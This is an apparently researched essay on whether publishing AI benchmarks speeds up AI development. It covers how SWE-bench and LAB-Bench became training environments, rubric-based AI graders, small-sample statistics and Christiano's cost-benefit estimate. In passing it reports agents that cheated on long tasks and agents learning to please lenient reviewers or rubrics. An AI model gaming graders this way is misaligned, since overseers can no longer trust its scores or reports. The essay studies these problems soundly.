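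Money from a programme for measuring AI agents helped pay for R2E-Gym, a collection of environments for training them. Jain and colleagues write that an Open Philanthropy grant for R2E supported their work on R2E-Gym. R2E, short for Repository2Environment, is the framework named in Open Philanthropy's benchmark grant to Koushik Sen's team at Berkeley, and Sen is a co-author of R2E-Gym.

The connection is looser for SWE-smith. Yang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for funding, but don't name a specific grant. Several of them worked at Princeton, where Open Philanthropy had funded a benchmark project under Karthik Narasimhan, another of SWE-bench's authors. Narasimhan appears in SWE-smith's acknowledgements but is not an author. The Princeton grant may have contributed to SWE-smith, but the acknowledgements don't establish that it did.

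The researchers published their training sets openly and said they wanted to help open models catch up with closed ones, and nothing here suggests that they misused the money. Their work does show how similar building an evaluation is to building training environments. The expensive part of a software benchmark is a workspace that runs and tests that can be trusted, and a team that has learned to build these for an evaluation can build thousands more for training.

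### What the case settles

This history shows that models can improve at realistic agent tasks through training. Within about fifteen months of SWE-Gym's release, open models of similar size went from resolving about one in five issues in SWE-bench Verified to resolving more than three in five. They learned from tasks in which an agent has to navigate a large body of real code on its own. Although SWE-bench tasks cover most of the path from issue to patch, they could still be turned into training environments because a program could reset the code and check the result.

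However, weaknesses in the tests carry over into training. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, and training on the same kind of test gives a model no signal about what those maintainers disliked. Fu's team found real pull requests whose tests checked for only the first seven characters of an identifier when the issue specified the whole identifier, so an agent that followed the issue would fail the tests.

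SWE-bench clearly influenced the datasets derived from it, since Pan's team ran its scripts and Badertdinov's team learned from its human annotations. It is much harder to say that SWE-bench made AI systems better at software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already resolving 58% of SWE-bench Verified issues before Yang's team used it as a teacher, so the public datasets did not produce the leading models.

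Anyone could also get the raw material, since GitHub held millions of repairs with their tests attached. Companies had strong commercial reasons to want agents that could program. In 2024, before the grant that supported R2E-Gym, researchers at Berkeley had published a way to turn code repositories into environments. Their early version had only 246 tasks, each of which required writing a single function, so they may well have learned a better format from SWE-bench. How much SWE-bench's publication sped developers up depends on whether they would soon have found that format without it.

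## Which other tests became training material and which did not

Researchers and companies have turned many tests besides SWE-bench into training material, including biology quizzes, data-science competitions and work in office software. SWE-bench may therefore not be a special case, even though software is unusually easy to copy, reset and check.

### Quizzes that became training sets

Some school mathematics tests were training material from the start. OpenAI researchers released GSM8K, a collection of word problems, in 2021 with 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. The DeepSeekMath team later used questions related to GSM8K and MATH to train its model with RL. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the effort to build RL environments began with code and mathematics. Demand for mathematics tasks may now be shrinking. An environment seller told them that these tasks are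 easy to create but that what a model learns from them transfers less well to other work.

LAB-Bench matters more for risk, because British and American government institutes used it to test models before release. FutureHouse, which built the benchmark, also trained agents on it. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) took 500 public questions from the benchmark's SeqQA section and 149 from LitQA2. SeqQA has textbook-style questions about DNA, such as how many pieces an enzyme will cut a sequence into. The answer to each LitQA2 question is in a particular research paper.

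The SeqQA and LitQA2 sections are both multiple-choice, which would normally make them poor training tasks because a model can guess. The team made them more useful by giving the agent tools to search for DNA sequences and simulate laboratory procedures for SeqQA, and to search a local library of papers for LitQA2.

The model was a small version of Llama 3.1 that solved only 1% of SeqQA tasks before training, so it had almost no successes of its own to learn from. The researchers first trained it to imitate 2,841 successful attempts by a larger model. They then repeatedly had it attempt the tasks and trained it on its own successes, which raised its score by another 14 percentage points. On LitQA2, its score rose from 30% to 72%.

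The team measured these results on questions that it had not used for training and that were not on the public internet, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. But the untrained model's score of 1% is far below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that it usually failed to operate the tools or submit an answer. Part of its improvement probably came from learning to do these things. It also had to learn that the test numbers the letters of a DNA sequence from 1, while the tools number them from 0.

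The small model scored 89% on SeqQA when the researchers took its most common answer from 945 attempts at each question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 87% in the two governments' pre-release test. The questions and tools differed, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, someone who judged biological ability by this score alone would have rated a model that runs on many consumer laptops about as highly as one of the best models of its time.

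Open Philanthropy funded LAB-Bench through its 2023 call for agent benchmarks. The *Aviary* team used LAB-Bench in training, but apparently without Open Philanthropy's money, since it thanks Eric and Wendy Schmidt for support.

Other developers may have trained on LitQA2 questions unintentionally. FutureHouse had marked the test with a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find a test in their training data and remove it, but some websites republished the questions without the string. The successor, *LABBench2* (2026), has more than 1,900 tasks and requires open responses to questions about images of figures and tables, which makes guessing harder. Developers can still write similar questions to train on.

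### Whole tasks that became environments

Machine-learning engineering has followed much the same path as software repair. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists MLE-bench among the tests that software can score. MLE-bench consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a set of data. The agent prepares the data, trains a model and submits predictions, and a program scores them. This is nearly all of a competitor's task but only part of an engineer's job, because the organisers have already chosen the problem and the measure of success.

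MLE-Dojo, released in 2025, packages more than 200 Kaggle competitions for training as well as testing. Kaggle suits this purpose well because it has many old competitions and most are scored on a continuous scale, so a developer can often tell which of two attempts is better even if neither would have won.

Developers can also optimise for a test without changing a model's weights. In the Darwin Gödel Machine project, coding agents rewrite the software around a fixed model, and the system selects which versions to keep by their scores on SWE-bench and another programming benchmark.

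The same package often serves for both testing and training on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands instead of clicking on a screen. Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, a leading platform for running such evaluations, is also one for RL training. Reflection AI trained Beam on terminal tasks too. Security puzzles are also easy to adapt for training, because a program can check whether the agent has found the hidden text.

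Training tasks for computer use take more work to build. An agent practising on the real Airbnb would make real bookings, so companies build working copies of websites and applications. Barber and Denain describe an Airbnb copy on which the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and an Excel copy in which it must summarise revenue by region. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. But a researcher at an AI developer warned them that many sellers had AI write the copies, which produced buggy websites that were useless for training.

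The evidence about customer service is less direct. The best-known benchmark, τ-bench, has the agent talk to a simulated customer while following a company's rules. Barber and Denain found growing interest in environments where an agent deals with a user over several exchanges, and in tasks such as updating customer records. This suggests that developers want to train for such work, but not that they have trained on τ-bench or copied it.

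Prime Intellect, a company that hosts a public collection of environments, has offered bounties for building them. The bounties covered environments based on prominent benchmarks and on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Prime Intellect has also tested agents on that contest, and Kirgis and colleagues list its report that the agents beat the human record. The contest has therefore been a competition for people, a test for agents and a training task.

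Developers have thus trained on both quizzes and nearly whole tasks. So far, the presence of many steps has done little to prevent it.

### A market for practice

Building environments for AI agents is now a substantial business. In February 2026, a Scale AI product manager said that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). In July, Bespoke Labs, which builds environments for both training and testing agents, raised $40 million from two venture capital firms and insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

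Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task typically sells for $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases for $20,000. The typical price is 10 to 100 times what OpenSWE's builders spent on each software environment. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. If the Slack copy supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. A customer who wants exclusive use of an environment pays four to five times as much.

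Chinese developers buy from American sellers too. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* puts sales of American data to Chinese AI companies, including environments, at roughly half a billion dollars. Some sellers buy companies' private code archives, which contain old bugs and the engineers' fixes. SWE-bench was built in essentially the same way, but from public code.

Most of the demand is for training. One person at an environment company estimated that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Sellers have an incentive to describe a booming market, and they often don't know how customers use their products. But several sources with different customers describe the same growth.

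Developers who buy training environments also want longer, more complete tasks. Coding environments have begun to include the tools engineers use to assign and discuss work, as well as a repository and its tests. One founder expected agents to practise "full end-to-end tasks" that run across several browser tabs and applications. If that is right, developers are paying to train on whole tasks, even though testing whole tasks was supposed to make a test hard to train on.

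Benchmarks may influence which training environments developers build. In November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel said it was puzzling that models seemed smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, replied that developers have great freedom in choosing what to train on with RL. He suggested that they inadvertently "take inspiration from the evals" because they want good scores when they release a model and ask what training would help.

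Sutskever compared AI models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models generalise poorly, like the first student, so their high scores are weaker evidence of how well they will do other work.

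Sutskever was offering a possible explanation, and his description of other companies' environment teams was secondhand. His account fits Prime Intellect's bounties and the DAPO team's use of AIME's format. If he is right, developers have a reason to imitate any test whose scores they advertise, whether it covers a whole task or a component skill. A better score on a private test of virus production would add little to a company's sales.

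Scale AI's product manager also told Kantrowitz that RL brings some generalisation but has "fundamental limitations". If a model trained on one kind of office work improves little at another, developers need environments for each. Evaluators could then learn more from testing work for which nobody has yet built a training environment, though in a market this large someone may soon build one.

### Tests that have offered less to train on

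Several tests have given developers much less to work with, but for different reasons.

| Test | Who or what judges success | Main obstacle to training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial with novices | Laboratory results | An attempt takes a person up to eight weeks, and the person cannot start again as a novice |
| FrontierMath | A program that checks answers | The problems are unpublished |
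| AISI's Zero Energy network | A program | It is a single network, and a typical run costs $168 |
| Publishing an app on Apple's App Store | Apple's reviewers | Apple took ten days to decide, and the attempt cost about $1,000 |
| Answering the question of an unpublished research paper | The paper's authors | An attempt takes six days, up to $3,000 and an expert's careful review |

Human trials are probably the hardest tests to train on directly, because every attempt would need new participants and the result depends on them as well as on the model. A developer could still learn from the findings. For instance, novices in the laboratory trial made little use of images, so a developer could train its model to ask for photographs, which might make it more helpful to novices.

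Keeping a task set private helps keep those particular questions out of training data. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy recommended that benchmark builders hold back a representative private set and compare scores on the private and public questions. A model that does much better on the public questions was probably trained on them.

How well privacy protects a test depends on who has access to it. When OpenAI reported o3's score on FrontierMath, it had run the test itself and had access to the benchmark. That doesn't prove OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders could not rule it out, as they could have if nobody at OpenAI had seen them. Keeping questions private also doesn't prevent a developer from writing similar ones. FutureHouse wrote its new SeqQA test questions by the same procedure as the public ones, and a developer could use that procedure to write thousands for training.

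The expense of simulations is a weaker barrier to training on them. A large developer could afford many attempts at Zero Energy, but it lacks a few hundred different networks to train a model on. AISI spent five months building one, though a developer that valued the skill could hire people to build more.

Kapoor and colleagues call their App Store experiment an open-world evaluation, meaning a long, messy real-world task that people assess by studying the agent's behaviour closely. Such evaluations typically cover one task or a few, and people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test. The team argues that developers can optimise for any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark, which is one way benchmarks can overstate what agents can do in real settings. The team adds that benchmarks can just as easily understate it, for instance when a capable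 agent fails because a website blocks automated visitors.

The App Store experiment was protected from becoming training material by its dependence on Apple's reviewers, as its costs show. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, for $25. Almost all the other costs came from checking whether Apple had made a decision. A developer could copy Apple's forms, as sellers copy Slack, and let an agent practise building and submitting apps thousands of times. But the copy would lack Apple's reviewers, so the agent would get no practice at satisfying them.

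Some of the tasks that Kapoor and colleagues count as open-world evaluations are not hard to train on. In one, a researcher at Anthropic had a team of agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. This took two weeks and cost about $20,000, but software could check the result, and the compiler passed 99% of a standard set of tests. In another, a Claude model played a Pokémon game, which a developer can restart as often as it likes. Close human study made these evaluations more informative, but developers could still train models on the tasks.

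Kirgis and colleagues designed what they call a shadow evaluation, which is harder to train on. They found two AI research papers that had been submitted to a conference but not yet made public. They gave an agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate computing resources for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

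The authors rejected both results, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had read the literature, repaired broken computing setups and run hundreds of experiments without help. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and left more than half of their money unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

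Before the result was known, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The collaborators also gave a median 30% chance that the work would earn at least a weak acceptance. They therefore underestimated the agents' engineering and may have somewhat overestimated their research judgment, though two papers are too few to settle the second point.

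Each group of eight training attempts at one such question would cost up to $24,000, and an author would have to review eight papers on the same subject. An evaluator can also use a new unpublished paper each time. But AI companies have their own unpublished research and employees who know the answers. Barber and Denain note that expertise in AI research is one reason developers build environments in-house. A large company may therefore be better able to build shadow evaluations than the evaluators who invented them.

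### Can models take over the grading?

If a model can judge the work as well as an expert, the need for human judgment is no longer an obstacle to training. Companies already sell training environments on this basis. In ChinaTalk's example, a developer buys a copy of PowerPoint with a rubric listing what makes a good presentation. The seller might hire management consultants and designers to write the rubric. A model can then apply it to every presentation the agent makes, so the experts only need to write it once.

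Evaluators have also replaced expert graders with language models. OpenAI designed GDPval for expert graders, but people often cite results from GDPval-AA, a version that a language model grades. Tests of AI research are starting to use language models as graders too. MLR-Bench has 201 research topics, and a language model uses a rubric to score both the stages of the work and the finished paper.

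A model's verdict can be a poor substitute for a person's. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did. Even if the judge accepted every good project, about 65% of the work it accepted was not good enough. A developer who used its verdicts for RL would mostly reward bad work, and the agent could learn to repeat some of the flaws.

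Kirgis and colleagues report that a model acting as a conference reviewer never recommended accepting the agents' draft research papers, and that it noticed many of the faults the authors later raised. They point out that a reliable reviewer of this kind could drive quick progress through RL. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have performed just as well.

The AI reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the faults as equally important. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. An agent trained against such a lenient reviewer could learn to get good reviews without doing better research.

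Rubrics therefore seem to be removing much of what kept tests involving office documents from becoming training material, because experts can list most of what they want and a model can inspect the file. They have not yet clearly done so for research, where the hard part is judging whether the question has been answered in a way worth publishing. Rubrics also do not help a developer when scoring a task requires living cells or a decision from Apple.

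Human graders remain useful to evaluators even when developers train with rubrics. If a model's score rises sharply under the rubric but barely rises with human graders, the developer has probably taught it to satisfy the rubric. The evaluator needs only a few dozen human verdicts to notice a large difference.

### The price of resisting training

The features that make a test hard to train on also make it harder to use. The most obvious obstacle is money, but when a test needs expert graders, a shortage of suitable people can limit it more. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed an expert on its exact question and days of review.

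Outsiders also find it harder to check the results of private tests. METR's maintainers could show that SWE-bench's tests were too lenient because anyone can examine the tasks and the agents' patches. One of Kirgis's two papers was still unpublished when the team reported its results, so the team withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs. A wrong answer in a private test can go unnoticed for longer because few people can look for it.

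Real-world evaluations are also hard to repeat. The App Store's rules may change, and an agent tested next year may find an account of this year's experiment online. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that results can vary more from run to run than from agent to agent, and so cannot cleanly rank models.

Small samples make this worse. On The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and its newer version in 6 of 10. It would be natural to conclude that the newer version was twice as good. To see how uncertain that is, let p be the observed success rate and n the number of attempts. A standard 95% interval for the true rate, the Wilson interval, is

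[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10, this gives about 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10, about 31% to 83%, so the intervals overlap a great deal. If the two versions were equally good and completed 9 of their 20 combined attempts, the newer one would still get at least 6 of those successes about 18% of the time.

An evaluator would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. At $168 per attempt, the 80 attempts would cost about $13,000, which a government institute can afford. At $3,000 per attempt, they would cost $240,000, and experts would also have to review 80 papers. More money can therefore largely solve the noise problem when a program grades the attempts, but not when the test depends on scarce experts.

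Ten attempts are still enough for some decisions. Even 3 successes show that the model can complete the attack, which may be all someone needs to know before strengthening safeguards. But ten attempts are much less useful for measuring a trend or deciding which of two models is more dangerous.

Private sets can also be too small to show whether a model has seen the public questions. FutureHouse held back 49 of LitQA2's 248 questions. If a model's true accuracy were 72% on both the public and the private questions, its two scores could easily differ by 10 points by chance. Only a gap of about 14 points or more would be clear evidence that it had seen the public ones.

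Repeated attempts don't help when there are too few different tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or longer. If an agent can do 4 of the 5, the Wilson interval for the share of such tasks it can do runs from 38% to 96%. Running the agent a hundred times on each would measure its performance on those five tasks precisely, but would reveal little about other work of the same length.

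## How much a published test speeds developers up

A published test speeds up AI development only if it leads developers or investors to act sooner than they otherwise would have. Suppose a new benchmark shows that a company's agents cannot reconcile two sets of accounts, and the company fixes this within a month. If customer complaints would have led to the same fix three months later, the benchmark sped up the development of one skill by three months. If the company had already found the weakness through its own testing, publication made no difference, however easy the benchmark is to train on.

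### Four channels

Publishing a test can give developers a target. A New York Times reporter who visited METR writes in *How do you measure an AI boom?*, republished by The Indian Express, that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores". Publishing a test can also give developers a method for making training tasks, as it did with SWE-bench.

Test results can draw developers' attention to a weakness or to a method that works. Some people in the field argue that OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, did more to speed up AI than any agent software a benchmark team could write, because the scores convinced other developers that letting a model reason for longer improves its performance. Nobody seems to have tested this claim.

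Anthropic has acted as if some information about its progress would help its rivals. METR wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, but the choice suggests that Anthropic worried more about rivals learning how it works than how fast it is improving.

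Finally, test results can attract money, which speeds up development even if no developer trains on the test. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital called the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". Its article *2026: This is AGI* cites METR's measurements and assumes that the length of tasks agents can do doubles about every seven months. It projects that agents will reliably do a full day of expert work by 2028 and a year of it by 2034. It also urges founders to build products that sell finished work.

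Striking results on whole tasks may attract the most money, because investors can estimate the value of a day of an engineer's work more easily than the value of a rise from 80% to 90% on a biology quiz. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks on which everyone would agree that a high score implies a real-world capability. A test that persuades a sceptical official of this will probably persuade investors too.

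It is hard to say how much spending METR's chart has caused. According to the New York Times article, companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of continuing the chart's upward path. But those companies also had their own test results and customers to inform their decisions. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it had reason to cite an encouraging chart whether or not the chart had changed Sequoia's views.

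Investors may also react to noise. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's chart created much of the impression in early 2026 that progress was speeding up, especially through its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, and its staff urged people not to treat the latest results as certain.

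Unflattering results could instead discourage investment in AI. When METR found that AI tools had slowed experienced developers down, sceptics treated this as proof that the boom in AI coding was mostly hype. In the forum discussion *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, Guthmann (2026) therefore lists the effect on investment as uncertain.

### Christiano's estimate

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, argued that its evaluation team (later METR) should share its tasks, results and detailed descriptions of what agents do well and badly. He was even willing to share small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results.

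Christiano thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI capabilities could cut the risk by tens of percent. For example, a company decides how carefully to protect a model partly by how much harm a leak could do, so a company that underestimates its model will protect it too little. Even a cautious company might wrongly believe its model cannot tell a test from the real world. He also expected governments to react mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities.

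He accepted that publication could speed up development by attracting investment and helping researchers see what to improve. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of publication were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster development. One reason was that the people keenest to scale up AI were already pushing hard enough to run short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would add little. Another was that people who work with models every day already know what the models can do, so published information mostly helps everyone else.

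He also doubted that new ideas depend much on any one publication. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently found that a model can do better if it writes out its reasoning.

Christiano argued that if improving agents brings AI progress forward by one day now, later progress will be slower, because part of that day comes from easy improvements that someone would otherwise have made later. He guessed that this slowdown would recover half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought a later day was worth more, perhaps twice as much for technical safety work, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and more people would be working on the problem.

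If r is the part of a day that comes back, and v is the value of a later day compared with a day now, then the net effect of each day of acceleration, measured in present days, is

rv − 1.

With r = 0.5 and v = 2, the gain and the loss cancel out. With the same v, the world gains the equivalent of 0.8 days if r = 0.9 and loses a full day if r = 0. Christiano thought getting half a day back would probably be a good trade, since he valued later days even more highly for policy work, but he remained ambivalent about extra investment overall.

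### What has changed since 2023

Some of Christiano's assumptions about agents no longer hold. In 2023, a typical agent was an ordinary language model that a simple program prompted repeatedly, and each step was one a person might approve of. He called such agents "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". He thought they might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

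Developers now train agents on long tasks with reinforcement learning (RL), which reinforces whatever the grader accepts. Sequoia Capital credits this training, along with better software around the model, for agents working longer. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes long-task runs that appeared successful but in which the agent had cheated.

Christiano also thought that recent progress had come mainly from larger and more efficient models and had depended little on researchers knowing in detail where models fail. This was more plausible when developers mostly trained bigger models on more text. A developer that buys RL environments can use that knowledge to order tasks that target a particular weakness.

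The half-day estimate assumed that agents were a neglected area where easy improvements remained. In a footnote, Christiano explained that r tends to be positive where investment is low and negative where it is high, although he thought it was probably positive for software progress in general. Agents now attract heavy investment, including a large market in training environments, so r is probably lower than he guessed.

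AI's growing role in AI research could lower r further. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused this. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

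If the speed of progress depended only on how good the current models are, a developer that got one day ahead now would reach every later level one day early. It would lose none of that lead later, so r would be zero. In practice, progress also depends on how fast people can build chip factories and power stations, so the developer might still lose some of the lead. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but the company redacted that part of the analysis, so outsiders cannot check it.

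Christiano's guess that the benefits were 5 to 10 times the harms did not rely on agents being especially safe, so dropping that assumption doesn't change it. The other changes do increase the harm. If acceleration is three times as harmful as he thought, the benefits are about 1.7 to 3.3 times the harms, which would still favour publishing. But the factor of three is invented, and his guess about the benefits was very rough too.

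### A survey of people who worry about AI

Before Open Philanthropy launched its 2023 call, Cotra wanted to know whether her colleagues thought it was a mistake. If several funders could each launch a risky project, the most optimistic one might go ahead even if most of the others thought it harmful. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse.

She wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had spent several years working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI. She asked whether the call would be positive or negative, leaving aside what else the money could do. Of the 30 who answered, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Their instincts were more divided, with 11 of the 30 saying they felt torn or found the question complicated.

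Even if all 17 people who did not answer were opposed, the 25 in favor would still be a majority of the 47. Cotra's choice of whom to ask is a more serious limitation. She tried to include academics, company employees, policy specialists and the most pessimistic researchers, but all of them belonged to one fairly small field, and some had a stake in the answer. Those who agreed to be named include Christiano and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Cotra disclosed that she was married to Christiano. She also told people in the invitation that she expected the benefits to outweigh the harm.

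The survey is therefore good evidence that Cotra was not overriding her colleagues, but very weak evidence about the size of the acceleration, which she did not ask anyone to estimate.

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that he had no idea, mainly because he doubted the benefits. He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and he knew of no workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities arrived. If he is right, even a small acceleration could outweigh the benefits.

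Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate takes place, leaned positive. His answer depended on how much research into more capable agents the call would pay for or encourage. He would have objected to a $5 million training run on many game environments, but thought runs costing under about $1 million were probably fine.

R2E-Gym, partly funded by an Open Philanthropy grant, is a difficult case for this rule. Its creators trained fairly small models, probably well within Habryka's limit. But they also published thousands of training tasks, which anyone can use in a much larger training run.

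### Who gains from the results?

Charlie Steiner, who works on AI alignment, asked in an online discussion how capability benchmarks were supposed to help with safety. He said he had little use in his work for knowing how good models were at machine-learning tasks, and he was not sure what legislators would do with the information. But a company building an AI to do machine-learning research would clearly value a test that showed where to improve. Others replied that any rule with a capability threshold needs a way to measure the capability, and that many policymakers would want to regulate AI if they believed it would become very powerful.

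Some critics objected to the choice of grantees. The forum user defun (2024) pointed out in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two of Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants had gone to professors who also build agents, Narasimhan at Princeton and Graham Neubig at Carnegie Mellon University. Neubig co-founded a company whose main project was an open-source software agent. Open Philanthropy had anticipated the objection. As defun notes, its staff member Max Nadeau had said that testing what models can do often requires building a capable agent, but that most of the effort should go into measurement.

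Better tools and instructions can greatly raise a model's success rate, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo in attacks on software flaws, so an evaluator who doesn't improve the agent may badly underestimate the danger. But publishing a better agent gives developers something they can use. Publishing the score without the agent would help developers less, but it would also make the result harder for outsiders to check.

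In the discussion that Guthmann started, Michael Dickens considered faster AI development by far the biggest drawback of benchmarks. He also doubted that benchmarks work as warnings. In his view, when a test reveals a new danger, safety researchers raise concerns and the people with power ignore them. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had released models even after finding that the models might have crossed thresholds for serious danger. Another participant, Nick Laing, expected that only an obvious leap in ability or an incident that affected the public would alarm people.

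The record partly supports them. Test results led both companies to strengthen their biology safeguards, but not to withhold the models. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down in response to hacking incidents involving AI agents. Measurement may have more effect when a company has said in advance what it will do. For instance, Anthropic had planned to have specific protections against theft and better internal monitoring in place by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. METR's finding bears directly on whether AI has reached that point.

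*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) comes from a critic who made a task for METR's suite and is "now less proud of having done that work". The essay finds that influential writing citing METR's chart puts no more emphasis on safety than other writing about advanced AI does. It gives particular weight to Sequoia's use of the chart, and concludes that such information currently helps companies and investors more than the public. People who use AI every day already have a fair idea of what it can do. The essay concedes that governments do seem to learn from the chart and might act on it in their citizens' interest.

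The essay also compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip keeps doubling. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that this had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies invested enough to keep up with the curve. A commenter on the essay replied that AI capabilities depend on model size, data and computing power, whatever anyone believes. The commenter added that METR published the chart on March 19, 2025, too late to have influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet or earlier models.

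Both could be partly right. People's beliefs may not affect what a given amount of training produces, but they do affect how much training companies pay for. The chart could therefore have sped up progress after March 2025, even though it did not create the trend it shows.

### Do developers need public tests?

Defenders of public benchmarks often reply that developers have their own internal tests, so publication mainly helps everyone else learn what companies already know. METR's investigation at Anthropic supports this, since the company had scores for three unreleased models that were better than any available to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, but that this was no longer plausible once the internal models were included.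 Many outsiders changed their minds after reading the report, although people inside the companies had been giving similar warnings for some time.

However, Anthropic measured this progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a method that outsiders developed and published, so its internal testing draws partly on public work.

The reply is also less convincing for developers that cannot afford large testing teams. Training sets derived from SWE-bench helped open models far more than they helped the leading ones. Publishing a test may therefore help weaker developers catch up more than it speeds up the leaders. That could still raise the overall pace if it puts more competitive pressure on the leaders.

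### Commercial demand as a rival explanation

Developers may choose what to train on mainly by what customers will pay for, rather than by whether a test covers a whole task. The table compares the two explanations using tests from different fields.

| | Component skill | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong commercial demand | Competition mathematics: developers train on such problems | Resolving a software issue: developers train on such tasks |
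| Weak commercial demand | Virology troubleshooting: no public sign that developers train to raise the score | A novice making a virus: no public sign of training, and each attempt would take weeks |

Where demand is strong, developers train on both kinds of test. If scope were the main influence, they would train much more on the tests in the left-hand column. The virology questions are the most useful comparison, because they are narrow and cheap to run and a program can grade many of them. Companies have blocked requests in virology instead of targeting these questions, so developers don't target every test of this sort. A participant in Steiner's discussion observed that companies can use bioweapons tests to improve their products, so in this case their profit motive aligns with the public interest.

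This is only modest evidence for the commercial explanation. Companies rarely disclose what they train on, and models improved greatly at virology questions anyway, perhaps through general progress and training in ordinary biology. Weak commercial demand also wouldn't stop a group that wants the harmful ability from training an open-weight model on published questions.

Some dangerous abilities have commercial value. Cyberattack skills overlap with ordinary programming skills. Tests of AI research are even more attractive to developers, because a developer whose agent gets better at research can use it to build the next model without selling it to anyone. Such a test could be unusually useful both for judging risk and as a training target.

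Commercial demand cannot be the whole explanation either, because developers also need a way to check the work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

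An AI company would gain a lot from a model that could design good evaluations, so weak demand is unlikely to explain that failure. Developers may have tried to train models to do this and failed, or may not have tried because no program can determine which evaluations are useful. Demand gives developers a reason to train for a task, and automatic checking lets them do it. A task's scope seems to matter much less than demand or automatic checking.

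### Measuring the effect

Developers would have made some of the progress that followed SWE-bench without it, because software repair was commercially valuable and easy to check. Comparing AI progress before and after a test appears is therefore not enough to measure the effect of publishing it.

A better experiment would choose at random which tests to publish. An evaluator could write tests for 20 kinds of office work and pair those that are similar in difficulty, ease of grading and commercial value. The evaluator would publish one test from each pair, keep fresh tasks for all 20 kinds of work private, and run new models on the private tasks for a year.

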